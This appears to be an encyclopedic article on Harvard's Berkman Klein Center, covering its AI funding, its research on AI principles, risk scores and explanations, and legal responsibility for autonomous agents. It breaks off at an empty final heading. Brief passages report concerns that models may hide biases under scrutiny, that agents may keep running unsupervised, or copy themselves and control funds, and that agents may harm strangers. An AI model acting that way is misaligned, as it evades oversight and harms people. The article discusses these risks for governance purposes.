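# The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard and its work on AI governance

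## The center and the initiative that paid for its early AI work

The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society is a research center at Harvard University that studies how digital technology changes society and how law and policy might guide that technology. It began at Harvard Law School in the 1990s, studying internet law. Artificial intelligence (AI) became one of its main subjects in 2017.

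The law professor Charles Nesson and Jonathan Zittrain started the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard's law school in 1996 as the "Center on Law and Technology," according to the center's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The center's *Funding & Support Policies* gives the founding year as 1997, when the Berkman family gave $5.4 million, but the earlier date is the one to use because the center existed before the gift. It became the Berkman Center for Internet & Society in 1998. In 2008 Harvard made it a university-wide center, though the law school still houses it. Its present name also honors Michael R. Klein, a lawyer and businessman who gave $15 million in 2016, according to the center's *Michael R. Klein Supports Future of Cyberspace Exploration and Study*.

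Zittrain, now a professor of law and of computer science, is faculty director and chairs the board, which consists mostly of Harvard professors. An executive director manages the center. Urs Gasser held that job for twelve years, until 2021, which includes nearly all of the period covered below. Sue Hendrickson succeeded him, followed by Elisabeth Sylvan as interim director. Alex Pascal, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, took over in July 2025 (Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

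The Berkman Klein Center has a small staff of 46, according to its 2024–25 report, *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space*. Far more people are attached to the center as fellows, faculty associates or affiliates, who do their own research and publish in their own names. The center takes no institutional position on policy and encourages its people to argue for their own positions, so an affiliate's essay expresses the affiliate's own views, even when the center's homepage links to it.

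Several of the center's other programs relate to AI. The Applied Social Media Lab, which opened in 2023 with backing from the businessman Frank McCourt, builds public-interest software. The lab grew out of the Institute for Rebooting Social Media, a temporary program that the center closed in 2025. metaLAB, a group in the digital arts and humanities, runs the AI Pedagogy Project, which offers teachers assignments and guides on AI. Youth and Media studies how people aged 12 to 18 use digital technology.

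### The donors and the two totals

On January 10, 2017, a group of donors launched the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. They chose the center and the MIT Media Lab as its "anchor institutions." The fund and the joint research program it paid for soon shared the name Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative.

The pledges GeekWire listed at the time totaled $27 million. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, promised $10 million each. The Knight Foundation, best known for funding journalism, promised $5 million, and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta promised $1 million each.

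Five years later, Etulain, Barry and Horváth evaluated the Initiative for Caribou Digital, a research and advisory firm, and gave the figure as $26 million, $1 million less than at launch. Their 2022 list of donors matches the one from the launch, except that Luminate, another Omidyar organization, replaces the Omidyar Network, and Pallotta is missing. Pallotta's $1 million accounts for the difference, but it is unclear whether the money never reached the fund or the evaluators left it out.

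### How the grants were chosen

The Miami Foundation, which manages money for other organizations as a community foundation, administered the fund but did not make its decisions. The Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* named eight principals of the fund. Four came from the anchors: Zittrain and Gasser from the center, and Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, and Tenzin Priyadarshi, the head of the lab's ethics program. When the anchors submitted their own proposal in June 2017, they addressed the cover memo to the fund's principals. The Knight Foundation also told applicants that it planned no open call.

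The first round gave nine organizations $7.6 million, of which $5.9 million (78%) went to the two anchors, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*. The Initiative did not set up a steering committee to advise on selection until October 2017, a month after the center signed its first-year grant agreement. The committee had 18 members, six of them voting. It hired a director, Tim Hwang, who coordinated the choice of projects with the two anchors. Etulain and colleagues write that the process was meant to reflect a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions made as opportunities came up and without much formal procedure.

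The initiative distributed money through three channels. The anchors received annual grants. "Network grants" went to organizations that Hwang or the anchors already knew. The AI and the News Challenge of 2019 was the only open competition.

| Recipient or channel | Awards | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The center (2017–2019) | 3 | $8,314,773 | 35.6% |
| MIT Media Lab (2017–2018) | 2 | $6,167,663 | 26.4% |
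| Network grants | 29 | $8,093,448 | 34.7% |
| AI and the News Challenge | 7 | $750,000 | 3.2% |
| Total | 41 | $23,325,884 | |

Together the anchors received $14.48 million, or 62% of the funding. Five network grants to other Harvard programs, including a follow-up fund for the center's own Assembly program, total another $1.3 million and raise the combined share of Harvard and the Media Lab to about 68%. The anchors also account for most of the 80% of funding that went to academic institutions, a share the evaluators criticize. Universities received a little under half of the money that did not go to the two anchors.

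The donors had picked the anchors before any selection process existed, and they wanted to move fast in a field that, as they later recalled, "hadn't taken shape at all," so none of this shows favoritism. Some of the quick grants succeeded. The largest network grant, $750,000, was early funding for The Markup, a newsroom that investigates how powerful institutions use technology and that had raised $25 million by the end of the grant. But that grant equaled the entire budget of the open competition, so organizations outside the anchors' circle could compete for about 3 percent of the initiative's money.

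The seven winners of the News Challenge were more varied than the other grantees. Tattle, an Indian project, built tools for archiving and checking material from WhatsApp, and its founders quit their jobs to turn it into an organization. The Rochester Institute of Technology worked on detecting faked video. Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking outlet, published eight investigations into AI in areas such as disability, work and justice. *The Seattle Times* spent a year covering AI. The other grants went to MuckRock and Legal Robot, which used machine learning to sort public documents, and to a journalism program at the City University of New York. Etulain and colleagues recommend that future funders survey a field before choosing grantees and consider a cap on each type of institution.

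### What the money bought besides papers

The center spent much of its $8.3 million on research, including a comparison of AI principles documents and work on risk scores in criminal courts. It spent the rest on bringing people together and teaching them.

Assembly, a program the center ran with the Media Lab, began before the Initiative. Developers and other technology professionals took a three-week course at Harvard, then spent twelve weeks building projects in teams. The program first focused on cybersecurity, and the Initiative later paid for a version about AI. Participants in that version produced ten projects, including frameworks and tools, and one member of the 2019 group later became a full-time ethicist at their company.

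The best-documented of these is the Data Nutrition Project, whose members designed a standard label for datasets, like the one on packaged food, so that developers can see what is missing from the data before they train a system on it. The project became an independent organization with its own $230,000 grant. Working with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York, the team found that none of the major dermatology datasets it examined had a representative range of skin colors. By 2022 the Berkman Klein Center had folded Assembly into the Institute for Rebooting Social Media, which has since closed.

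In 2017 the center and the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro hosted the three-day Global Symposium on AI and Inclusion in Rio, attended by more than 170 people from over 40 countries. They hosted it on behalf of the Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers, an association of academic institutes that the center had incubated. The network gave the center partners abroad and a way to hold the AI debate outside the United States and Europe. The center's AI project page on global governance and inclusion lists workshops in 2017 and 2018 in Seoul, Hong Kong, Bogotá and Beijing, the last with Tsinghua University.

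Digital Asia Hub, a research and convening organization in Hong Kong, came out of the same effort. The center also incubated it, and the Initiative later gave it $100,000. Its director, Malavika Jayaram, told the evaluators that when it started, nobody else seemed to be comparing trends across the region. The hub added a branch in Thailand and was still active when the evaluation appeared. Only six of the 39 grantees were based outside the United States, though the guest lists in these years were more international.

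The center ran the AGTech Forum, which briefed state attorneys general and their staff on privacy, cybersecurity and AI and drew people from 36 offices over four meetings. metaLAB staged more than 45 exhibitions of art about AI in 11 countries. The center also published free teaching materials on AI, which Facebook adopted and translated into more than 30 languages. The center and the Media Lab reported three university courses on AI ethics and governance, but none appeared to be running by 2022.

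### The evaluation and how far to trust it

The Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital in August 2021, when the money was nearly spent. The evaluators, Etulain and colleagues, read more than 200 documents, mostly proposals and reports that grantees had written for the fund, and interviewed 30 people. They also sent a survey to 37 grantees, and eight replied. The Initiative had never written down how its grants were supposed to produce change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct that reasoning before judging the results against it.

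They counted over 250 publications and 21 software products and prototypes. In a random sample of 45 academic papers, a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer. About one in three grantees gave examples of informing policymakers or companies. Ten grantees, or one in four, linked an actual change in policy or practice to their work. Seven grantees (18%) reported no impact beyond their outputs, and they had received only 6% of the money.

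The counts of publications and events are probably sound, because outsiders can check them. The policy figure is less certain. Of the 30 interviews, 28 were with grantees or the anchors and two were with outside organizations, so nearly everyone who spoke about the Initiative's effects had received its money. The evaluators did not estimate what would have happened without the grants, and they acknowledge that most examples of influence came from interviewees and that nobody measured them.

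The claims behind "one in four" vary widely in quality. One of the stronger claims is that research at the Oxford Internet Institute led to a bias test in Amazon's cloud software, because Amazon itself published an article crediting the research. A weaker claim comes from Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, which listed Twitter's ban on political advertising among changes its fellows had contributed to but conceded that direct attribution was difficult. Many people were pressing Twitter on the issue at the time.

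The center's most impressive claim is that its advice to an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, resulted in AI principles that 42 countries adopted. The evaluators cite a January 2019 report by the center as their source, but the OECD adopted the principles in May 2019, so the report cannot document that outcome. The center did advise the group, but expert groups have many advisers, and its involvement doesn't show how much its advice shaped the final text.

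The count of ten grantees with some effect on policy could also be too low. Some grantees had signed confidentiality agreements with technology companies or feared that discussing a relationship would damage it, and companies rarely disclose whose research they have used. Meedan, a nonprofit that makes fact-checking tools, told the evaluators that platforms had acted on its advice in ways it had underreported. The ten cases are best treated as leads, most of them unconfirmed.

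The evaluators criticized the community-building effort more bluntly. The anchors had promised a "common roof" for people working on AI ethics, but never defined who belonged to that community or organized regular contact among the grantees. Some interviewees thought a community existed and credited the two institutions. Others saw a healthy field that had never become a community, and one grantee called the broader field "a morass."

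### Ito's resignation and the Media Lab's grants

Ito resigned as director of the Media Lab on September 7, 2019, a day after *The New Yorker* reported that the lab had taken donations from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, and concealed the extent of its dealings with him. Ito was also a principal of the fund, so the scandal may have ended the partnership with the center.

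The dates do not fit that account well. The Media Lab received two Initiative grants, for 2017 and 2018, and only the center received a third, for 2019. The lab's last funded year therefore began well before the scandal, and the lab still filed its final report on that year in February 2020, five months after Ito left.

A connection cannot be ruled out. The center filed its own final report on its second year in September 2019, so the decision about third-year money may have come close to the resignation. Etulain and colleagues record that the lab had no third grant but do not say why. However, they interviewed Ito in January 2022, and they attribute the weakness of the partnership to the Initiative's structure and incentives, which never produced sustained collaboration between the two anchors. Each had its own grants and projects, with some joint work such as Assembly. This suggests that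 the partnership was already weak before the scandal.

### Who funds the center now

The Berkman Klein Center funding policy includes a public list of current funders, dated December 19, 2024, which names eleven sources and what each one pays for. Two of the Initiative's donors are still on it. Hoffman supports teaching tools and gave a further unrestricted gift, and the Knight Foundation pays for a fellowship in technology governance. Klein and the Berkman family continue to give. The MacArthur Foundation covers general operating and program costs through December 2026, and McCourt and his nonprofit Project Liberty fund the Applied Social Media Lab. The US National Science Foundation provided a research grant running through 2025.

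According to the policy, the center has no corporate funding now. In the past it accepted corporate gifts up to 10% of its annual budget. Companies and individuals must give without any promise of a product or result, and some individual donors remain anonymous. The center has also received shares of class-action settlements over privacy, including one against Facebook, but says it no longer holds any of that money.

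The list shows who funds the center and for what, but it omits amounts, so readers can't tell how heavily the center depends on any one donor. Some figures are available from donors. The MacArthur Foundation reports 21 grants to the center between 2003 and 2020, totaling $13.3 million, which is more than the center received from the Initiative. The list is also getting out of date. Two of its grants were due to expire in 2025, and it still includes donors to the Institute for Rebooting Social Media.

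It also predates the center's newest work on AI. In July 2026 the center announced a research program on AI and young people (*Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety*, 2026). Its partner is the Youth AI Safety Institute of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. The AI company Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund the institute, according to Geoffrey Fowler, a technology journalist and member of the institute. Funding the center's partner is different from funding the center, and a donor list from 2024 doesn't show whether any of their money reaches Harvard.

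## Research on AI principles, human rights, explanations and court risk scores

Most of the center's own AI research dates from the years of the Initiative's grants. The most widely read piece compares AI principles documents, in which governments, companies and other bodies set out how people should build and use AI. Jessica Fjeld, the lawyer who led the comparison, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* that new documents were coming "in waves" in early 2018. They shared some vocabulary, but she could not tell how similar they were and wanted "some kind of yardstick."

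Fjeld was then assistant director of the Cyberlaw Clinic, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly meta analysis shows AI ethics principles emphasize human rights*. The Harvard Law School clinic is based at the center, and its students do supervised legal work for outside clients. Its lawyers contributed to much of the center's AI research. Mason Kortz co-led a paper on explanations, and Christopher Bavitz and Vivek Krishnamurthy co-wrote a report on human rights.

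### Comparing 36 sets of principles

Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, compared 36 prominent documents. They chose the documents by judgment, looking for influential texts from different regions and kinds of author. The sample includes principles from Google, the OECD and a group in Beijing. The team coded the documents' recommendations by hand into 47 principles, which they grouped under eight themes.

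| Theme | Principles in the theme | Documents that mention the theme |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 6 | 100% |
| Privacy | 8 | 97% |
| Accountability | 10 | 97% |
| Transparency and explainability | 8 | 94% |
| Safety and security | 4 | 81% |
| Professional responsibility | 5 | 78% |
| Human control of technology | 3 | 69% |
| Promotion of human values | 3 | 69% |

A chart published with the paper shows what percentage of each theme's principles a single document mentions. Human control has three principles: human review of automated decisions, the ability to opt out of them, and a residual category for general calls to keep people in charge. A document that mentions two of the three scores 67% on that theme. The table above instead shows the percentage of documents that mention at least one principle in a theme, so its 69% for human control includes documents that mention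 only one of the three.

A document counts as mentioning a theme if it includes just one of the theme's principles, so themes with more principles are easier to mention. Accountability has ten, from impact assessments to environmental responsibility, while human control has only three. The four themes with six or more principles are also the four mentioned in the largest shares of documents. That may be because documents say more about popular themes, which gives coders more material to divide into principles, but the pattern still makes the ranking a poor guide to how much the drafters cared about each theme.

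### How much agreement there was

Fjeld and colleagues called the eight themes a "normative core." The more recent documents tended to cover all eight, which they took as a sign that the people writing such documents were starting to converge. They cautioned that their sample was subjective, so its percentages don't describe AI principles in general, and they warned of a wide gap between stating a principle and achieving it.

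A larger 2019 study by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich gives reason for more caution. They searched systematically for AI ethics guidelines and found 84, with no principle appearing in all of them. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Privacy appeared in 47, or 56%, compared with 97% in the Harvard sample. The two teams defined their categories differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a 41-point gap is large. Part of it is probably because the Harvard team picked prominent documents, which may be more thorough than the rest.

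Jobin and her coauthors also found that documents using the same word disagreed about what it meant, why it mattered, whom it bound and how to put it into practice. Fairness, the only theme in all 36 of Fjeld's documents, is an example. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. When the two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, no imperfect tool can equalize both measures, so a commitment to "fairness" doesn't settle which one to equalize.

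The study therefore supports a modest version of its claim, that by 2019 prominent documents had a common list of topics. Ienca and Vayena (2020), who later mapped the field for the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organization, still found debate over what "ethical AI" consists of and which requirements would achieve it. The yardstick was nevertheless useful, and the paper had 30,991 downloads from the research site SSRN by July 2026, though downloads don't measure whether it led anyone to draft a better policy.

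### From principles to law

Fjeld and colleagues regarded principles as a starting point that would have little effect without supporting laws, policies and professional practice. Critics charged that companies published principles to delay regulation. At least one of the 36 documents contributed to a law. An expert group appointed by the European Commission issued ethics guidelines in 2019, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 cites them in its preamble.

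The Act turns several of the themes into legal duties. Companies that make "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, must check their training data for bias, keep records, meet standards of accuracy and security, and design the system so that a person can override or stop it. Companies must also make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. The Act requires much less on professional responsibility and human values, and it leaves goals such as inclusive design largely to voluntary codes. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. A Council of Europe treaty on AI, opened for signature in 2024, also covers privacy, equality, transparency and accountability, but in broader terms.

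Urs Gasser, then the center's executive director, and the Brazilian computer scientist Virgilio Almeida sketched how ethics and law might fit together in "A Layered Model for AI Governance" (2017). They borrowed the idea from the internet, which engineers split into layers that people can change separately. The bottom layer of their model is technical and covers data and algorithms, including standards and ways to hold an algorithm's operator accountable. The middle layer is ethical and covers principles and criteria for judging systems. The top layer is social and legal and covers institutions and regulation. For example, a rule against discriminatory lending would belong in the top layer and depend on a definition of discrimination in the middle layer and a test in the bottom layer that can detect it.

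Gasser and Almeida expected work on the technical layer to come first and the legal layer to take longest. In Europe, legislators partly reversed this order by passing the AI Act before the technical standards meant to support it were finished. The model is more reliable as a list of what a rule depends on than as a guide to which layer develops first.

Gasser later moved to the Technical University of Munich and wrote *Guardrails* (2024) with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford. They argue that societies have always guided individual decisions through norms and institutions, and that rules for AI should preserve people's ability to choose and to learn from mistakes. They doubt that technical restrictions alone can do this.

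### Human rights and the practice AI replaces

Of the 36 documents in Fjeld's review, 64% mention human rights, but only five use them as their overall framework. Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues had already argued for this framework in *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (2018), which the center published. They pointed out that France and India had each released an AI strategy of more than 100 pages that barely mentioned human rights. In their view, human rights law, unlike ethics statements, offers norms that states have already agreed to, in treaties that courts have spent decades interpreting. The Canadian government sponsored the report, but the views in it are the authors' alone.

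Raso and colleagues' main contribution is a method for judging an AI system's effect on people's rights by comparing it with the earlier practice. The comparison matters because the institutions that adopt AI already affect those rights, for better or worse. Without it, critics blame AI for old injustices and enthusiasts credit it with too much. The researchers applied the method to six uses of AI: risk scores in criminal justice, credit scores, medical diagnosis, online content moderation, hiring, and essay grading.

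A risk score used to decide whom to jail before trial can help some defendants and harm others. The baseline for comparison is a judge working alone, often in a hearing of a few minutes. Judges already jail some people who would have returned to court, and treat some groups more harshly than others. If the score leads a judge to release a low-risk defendant, it improves that person's right to liberty. If its designers trained it on arrest records from heavily policed neighborhoods, it may raise the scores of people who live there and harm their right to equal treatment. If the vendor keeps the formula secret, a defendant who scores badly has less chance to contest the evidence, which affects the right to a fair hearing.

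Across the six cases, Raso and colleagues concluded that AI affected privacy more than any other right, and that its effects on privacy, equality, free expression and work had so far been more negative than positive. They also stressed that a system can be accurate and still be unfair, because accurate data can reflect past injustice.

The report's proposed remedy draws on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which ask companies to look for harms they may cause, prevent them and compensate victims. Filippo Raso said in Harvard Law School's *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence on human rights* that these principles define companies' obligations "regardless of national law." But the principles aren't binding, so a company can't be taken to court for ignoring them. The report partly accepts this limit, since it expects complaint procedures outside the state to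 help only some victims and gives governments an important role in providing remedies.

### Risk scores in court

The strongest argument for court risk scores also compares them with human judges. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied bail decisions in New York City and estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could cut jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime. If that is right, refusing to use a score keeps many people in jail without reducing crime.

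That figure comes from a simulation in which judges follow the algorithm, and real judges often don't. Megan Stevenson, a law and economics scholar, studied Kentucky, where judges had to consider a risk assessment starting in 2011. Releases rose only slightly, and the gain faded as judges went back to their old habits. Scores can reduce detention, but how much depends heavily on how judges use them.

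Most of the debate about court risk tools was over whether their forecasts were accurate and unbiased. In *Interventions over Predictions* (2017), written with money from the Initiative's fund, Chelsea Barabas of the MIT Media Lab, Zittrain, Ito and two coauthors objected to the tools' purpose. They argued that courts should use data to diagnose what drives crime and find out which interventions help. Ordinary risk tools find correlations, such as that people with some trait reoffend more often. Correlations don't show whether changing a person's situation would change the outcome, which takes experiments or other methods of causal inference.

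For example, a judge might jail a defendant whose risk score indicates a high chance of missing a hearing. Researchers doing a causal study would instead look at why defendants miss hearings. If many forget or have no transport, the court could send text reminders or pay bus fares for randomly chosen defendants and check whether they turn up more often than the others.

The causal approach is hard to apply in practice because causal studies are slow and many causes of crime, such as poor housing, lie outside a court's control. A judge still has to decide now whether to release someone, and that decision involves a forecast even if no one calculates it. Barabas and colleagues make a good case for studying the causes of crime, but a weaker one against using a tested score in the meantime.

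Some of the same people took the issue to the Massachusetts legislature, which was considering a bill to bring risk scores into pretrial decisions. In November 2017 a group of Harvard and MIT researchers, including Zittrain, Bavitz and Ito, sent lawmakers an open letter urging caution and more study before the state adopted any tool. The law Massachusetts passed in 2018 set up a commission to study bail. This is close to what the letter asked for, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter was the reason.

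The center also built a public database of the risk assessment tools used in American criminal justice. It records which factors each tool considers, where courts use it and whether anyone has tested its accuracy. The database is arguably more useful than the papers to a defense lawyer, who may need to know whether anyone has tested a tool on people like the client.

### What counts as an explanation

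A defendant or loan applicant who gets a bad result will usually want to know why. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, asked when the law should make AI systems answer that question. The ten members of their working group came from law, computer science and cognitive science, and met more than a dozen times. They defined an explanation as a description, in terms a person can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. A useful one answers at least one of three questions:

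- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases the same?

Explanations take time and effort, so people don't demand them for every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that people generally expect an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect an error. American law broadly follows this pattern, with many exceptions. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but a jury doesn't have to explain its verdict. A manufacturer may have to pay for injuries caused by a badly designed product even if it had good reasons for the design.

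Their central technical claim is that an AI system can meet these demands without anyone tracing its inner workings, just as a witness can explain a choice without describing neurons. A "local" explanation covers a single decision. For example, one loan application may have been rejected because of payment history and another because of low income. An explanation should also be "counterfactually faithful", meaning that if the bank tells an applicant that income was the deciding factor, the same applicant with a higher income should get the loan.

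"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" recommended treating the system that explains as separate from the system that decides. For an applicant with data x, the AI system produces a prediction ŷ. The explanation system produces a simple rule that gives its own prediction ỹ from the same data. The rule is faithful if ỹ matches ŷ for this applicant and for applicants who differ slightly. Suppose the rule is "deny if income is below $40,000." A regulator could run 100 slightly altered versions of the application through both systems. If the predictions match on 95, the rule is 95% faithful for those versions, and the regulator can examine the five mismatches.

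With this separation, the company can keep its model secret and other firms can specialize in explanations. A law can also require explanations for a set share of cases, which allows more complex reasoning where a simple rule would be less accurate.

The group was too optimistic in reasoning that designers train AI systems so that tiny changes in the input don't produce large changes in the output. Researchers had known since 2013 that changes too small to see could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The test would catch some of these failures, but only if the person running it tried the right changes.

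Doshi-Velez and colleagues were more cautious about two other problems. An explanation needs terms people understand, such as "age" or "hypertension," and someone has to choose them before training the system, but in a lawsuit the relevant terms often emerge only afterward. Removing a sensitive trait from the data also doesn't remove its influence, because a system can reconstruct age, gender or social status from data such as shopping records. To check for this, a company has to collect the trait it must not use, and the group wanted rules to stop the company from using that data for anything else.

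"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" recommended that, for now, AI systems should have to explain a decision whenever the law would require a person to. A stricter rule might push companies toward simpler and worse systems, and a looser one would let decision-makers use software to avoid explaining their decisions. Where explanation fails, the paper suggested statistics on overall performance or, in rare cases, mathematical proof. The EU's AI Act has since given people seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions a similar right to ask for the main elements of the decision and the role the AI system played in it.

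Zittrain later gave the name "intellectual debt" to society's reliance on answers that work but that no one can explain.

### TalkTuner and the 2025 workshop

The 2017 group worried about systems that infer personal traits without people's knowledge. In 2025 the center held a workshop on a tool that displays such inferences. According to *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), the tool began with a 2023 conversation in which the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT, in Portuguese, what to wear to a formal work event. It suggested a suit and addressed her as a man. When she proposed a dress, it switched to feminine forms. Viégas and her longtime collaborator Martin Wattenberg wondered whether the chatbot had an internal model of gender.

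Their lab at Harvard's engineering school built TalkTuner, a dashboard attached to an open model from Meta. It shows the chatbot's running estimates of the user's age, gender, education and economic status, with a confidence level for each. Weaver also lists race, but the lab's prototype did not include it. To build the dashboard, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict these traits from the numbers inside the model as it processes a conversation. A user can move a slider to change an estimate and see how the chatbot's answers change.

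The sliders matter because a probe alone can find information that the model never uses. If changing the "income" setting changes the answer, income was affecting it. This is the counterfactual test from the 2017 paper, except that the user changes the model's internal state rather than the written question.

The lab tried the dashboard on 19 students. Seven said without prompting that it made the system more transparent, while others found it uncomfortable to watch a machine infer who they were. The sample is too small to show how common these reactions are. Zittrain wrote in *The Atlantic* about the commercial risk that a car dealer's chatbot could use a friendly conversation to infer how much a buyer is ready to spend. He proposed that companies show people what their models "believe" about them and let them correct it.

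Viégas and Wattenberg, both faculty associates of the center, led the workshop with Zittrain. The notice for the center's *Inside the Black Box* lists researchers at the center as co-developers of the dashboard, but Weaver credits the lab, so it is safer to treat the tool as the lab's work and the workshop as the center's. According to the center, one question at the workshop was when the risks of reinforcing bias or enabling misuse might outweigh the benefits of transparency. Participants worried that some probes pick up stereotypes, that a simple display can mislead people about a complicated system, and that models might learn to hide their biases under scrutiny.

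They proposed testing such tools on real conversations, since the lab had trained its probes on synthetic ones. They also proposed giving users access to the traits a system infers about them, and wanted policies that encourage companies to open their models. TalkTuner needs access to the inside of the model, so outside researchers can't build a similar tool for a closed commercial chatbot unless its owner cooperates. The 2017 group, by contrast, had offered companies a way to explain decisions while keeping their models secret.

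## Legal responsibility for autonomous AI agents

The 2017 paper on explanations assumed that a court could identify whoever was responsible for an automated decision and order them to explain it. Since 2019, Zittrain and several colleagues have worked on cases where that assumption might fail, because nobody understands how a system gets its results or because nobody is responsible for what it does. In the Harvard Gazette article *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Jordi Weinstock, a senior adviser to the center, called this subject "the fulcrum of the conversation" at the center.

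### Intellectual debt

In a 2019 *New Yorker* essay, Zittrain described intellectual debt as the reliance on working answers that nobody can explain. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), most criticism of AI concerned its mistakes, but Zittrain also worried about what happens "when A.I. gets it right."

Medicine has long taken on this kind of debt. In *Intellectual Debt*, a book chapter based on the same argument, Zittrain notes that aspirin dates from 1897 but that nobody explained how it works until 1995. Patients were better off with the drug, so the debt was worth taking on. Machine learning spreads the same trial-and-error approach to many other fields because it finds patterns that predict well without explaining cause and effect.

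These debts compound when one system's output becomes another's input. Engineers build one model into a larger one and forget about it, while its training data goes stale and its accuracy falls. Zittrain's example in *The New Yorker* involved two much simpler programs. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers asking more than $1 million each for a used book about fly genetics. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, and the second seller's software set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, and they eventually passed $23 million.

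The first seller wanted to charge slightly less than the second, and the second probably didn't own the book and wanted enough margin to buy it from the first. Someone checking either program alone would have found nothing wrong. Nobody paid $23 million for the book, but systems that trade shares or run equipment could interact in the same way.

### Zittrain's proposals for controlling agents

In July 2024 Zittrain wrote an *Atlantic* article, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now," about systems that pursue a goal by acting in the world with little step-by-step direction. He treats agency as a matter of degree, and in a podcast shared by the Berkman Klein Center (2024) he compared it to a set of dials that run from 0 to 11. He was especially concerned about agents that people "set and forget," which might keep working long after their owners had lost interest or died.

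He proposed two measures, both modeled on the way the internet handles data. The first was a label identifying an agent's traffic as coming from an agent, with some way to trace it to the person responsible. The second was a standard way for agents to wind down after a certain time, number of actions or amount of impact. Packets of data already have a similar limit. Each carries a counter that every router lowers by one before passing the packet along, and the router that lowers it to zero discards the packet. An agent looking for a cheap flight might similarly expire after a week, whether or not it had found one.

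These measures require few resources, and they are easier to agree on before millions of agents are running. The packet counter works because routers enforce it, but an agent's expiry date depends on the person running the agent, unless the websites and hosting companies it uses also check the date. Later proposals from the center's staff have the same enforcement problem.

### The animal comparison

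Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at the MIT Media Lab and a former fellow of the center, had already argued that animals are a better guide to robots than humans. In *The New Breed* (2021), she wrote that comparing robots with people encourages companies to think about replacing workers and tempts people to blame the machine when something goes wrong. People have worked with animals for thousands of years, and the law has had to decide who pays when an animal hurts someone. Ancient law codes held the owner of an ox responsible if the owner knew it tended to gore people. Medieval courts sometimes put pigs on trial instead, which Darling treats as a mistake to avoid with robots.

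Weinstock, who also lectures at Harvard Law School, came to a similar comparison through a reading group on self-driving cars that he started leading about eight years ago. He developed it into the "canine agentic framework" with Zittrain and Josh Joseph, the center's chief AI scientist, partly in their course "Agentic AI and the Law." The framework rates an agent's domesticity (how closely it is tied to a responsible person or organization, or how well anyone can control it) and its danger (how much harm it could do). These two ratings give four types of agent. The examples here are adapted from Weinstock's interview and from Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*.

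| Type | Domesticity and danger | Example | Possible defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Domesticated, low danger | An airline chatbot that promises a discount by mistake | The airline |
| Pit bull | Domesticated, high danger | A system that helps rank emergency-room patients | The hospital or the manufacturer |
| Fox | Wild, low danger | An agent that spreads rumors about a programmer who rejected its code | Whoever launched it, if the victim can find them |
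| Wolf | Wild, high danger | An agent that empties a stranger's crypto wallet | Nobody, unless someone can trace it |

The framework helps sort cases quickly, and it shows why one rule would not suit all agents. A chatbot that gives bad advice doesn't need the supervision that a hospital system does. But even the easy cases can have more than one possible defendant. Farrar's example of a Pomeranian is a New York City chatbot that told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips. In response, the statistician Kaiser Fung pointed out in *AI dog collars* (Fung, 2026) that although nobody at City Hall wrote the model, someone at the AI vendor did.

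Having an owner also does not guarantee that victims will be compensated. Weinstock's example of a pit bull is military AI, which has a clear owner, but governments are often immune from lawsuits over what their armed forces do. The fox example is doubtful because somebody presumably set up the agent that smeared the programmer and paid for the model it ran on, so it may have had an owner whom the victim could not identify. Better records could help victims identify such an owner, but harm caused by an agent with no owner would need some other remedy.

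Weinstock expects both kinds. He describes systems with thousands of layers of agents, in which nobody can connect an injury to the person who gave the first instruction, and "stray dogs" that keep running after their task is over. In *Capitalizing untethered AI agents*, Cowen and Pearson (2026) add agents owned by shell companies with no money and agents launched from countries beyond the reach of American courts. These routes to the same result are plausible but mostly hypothetical. Lopez (2026) thinks ownerless agents need their own legal solution, but writes in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that nobody has yet documented one that copied itself to an independent server and controlled its own funds.

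### The Charter of the AI Forest

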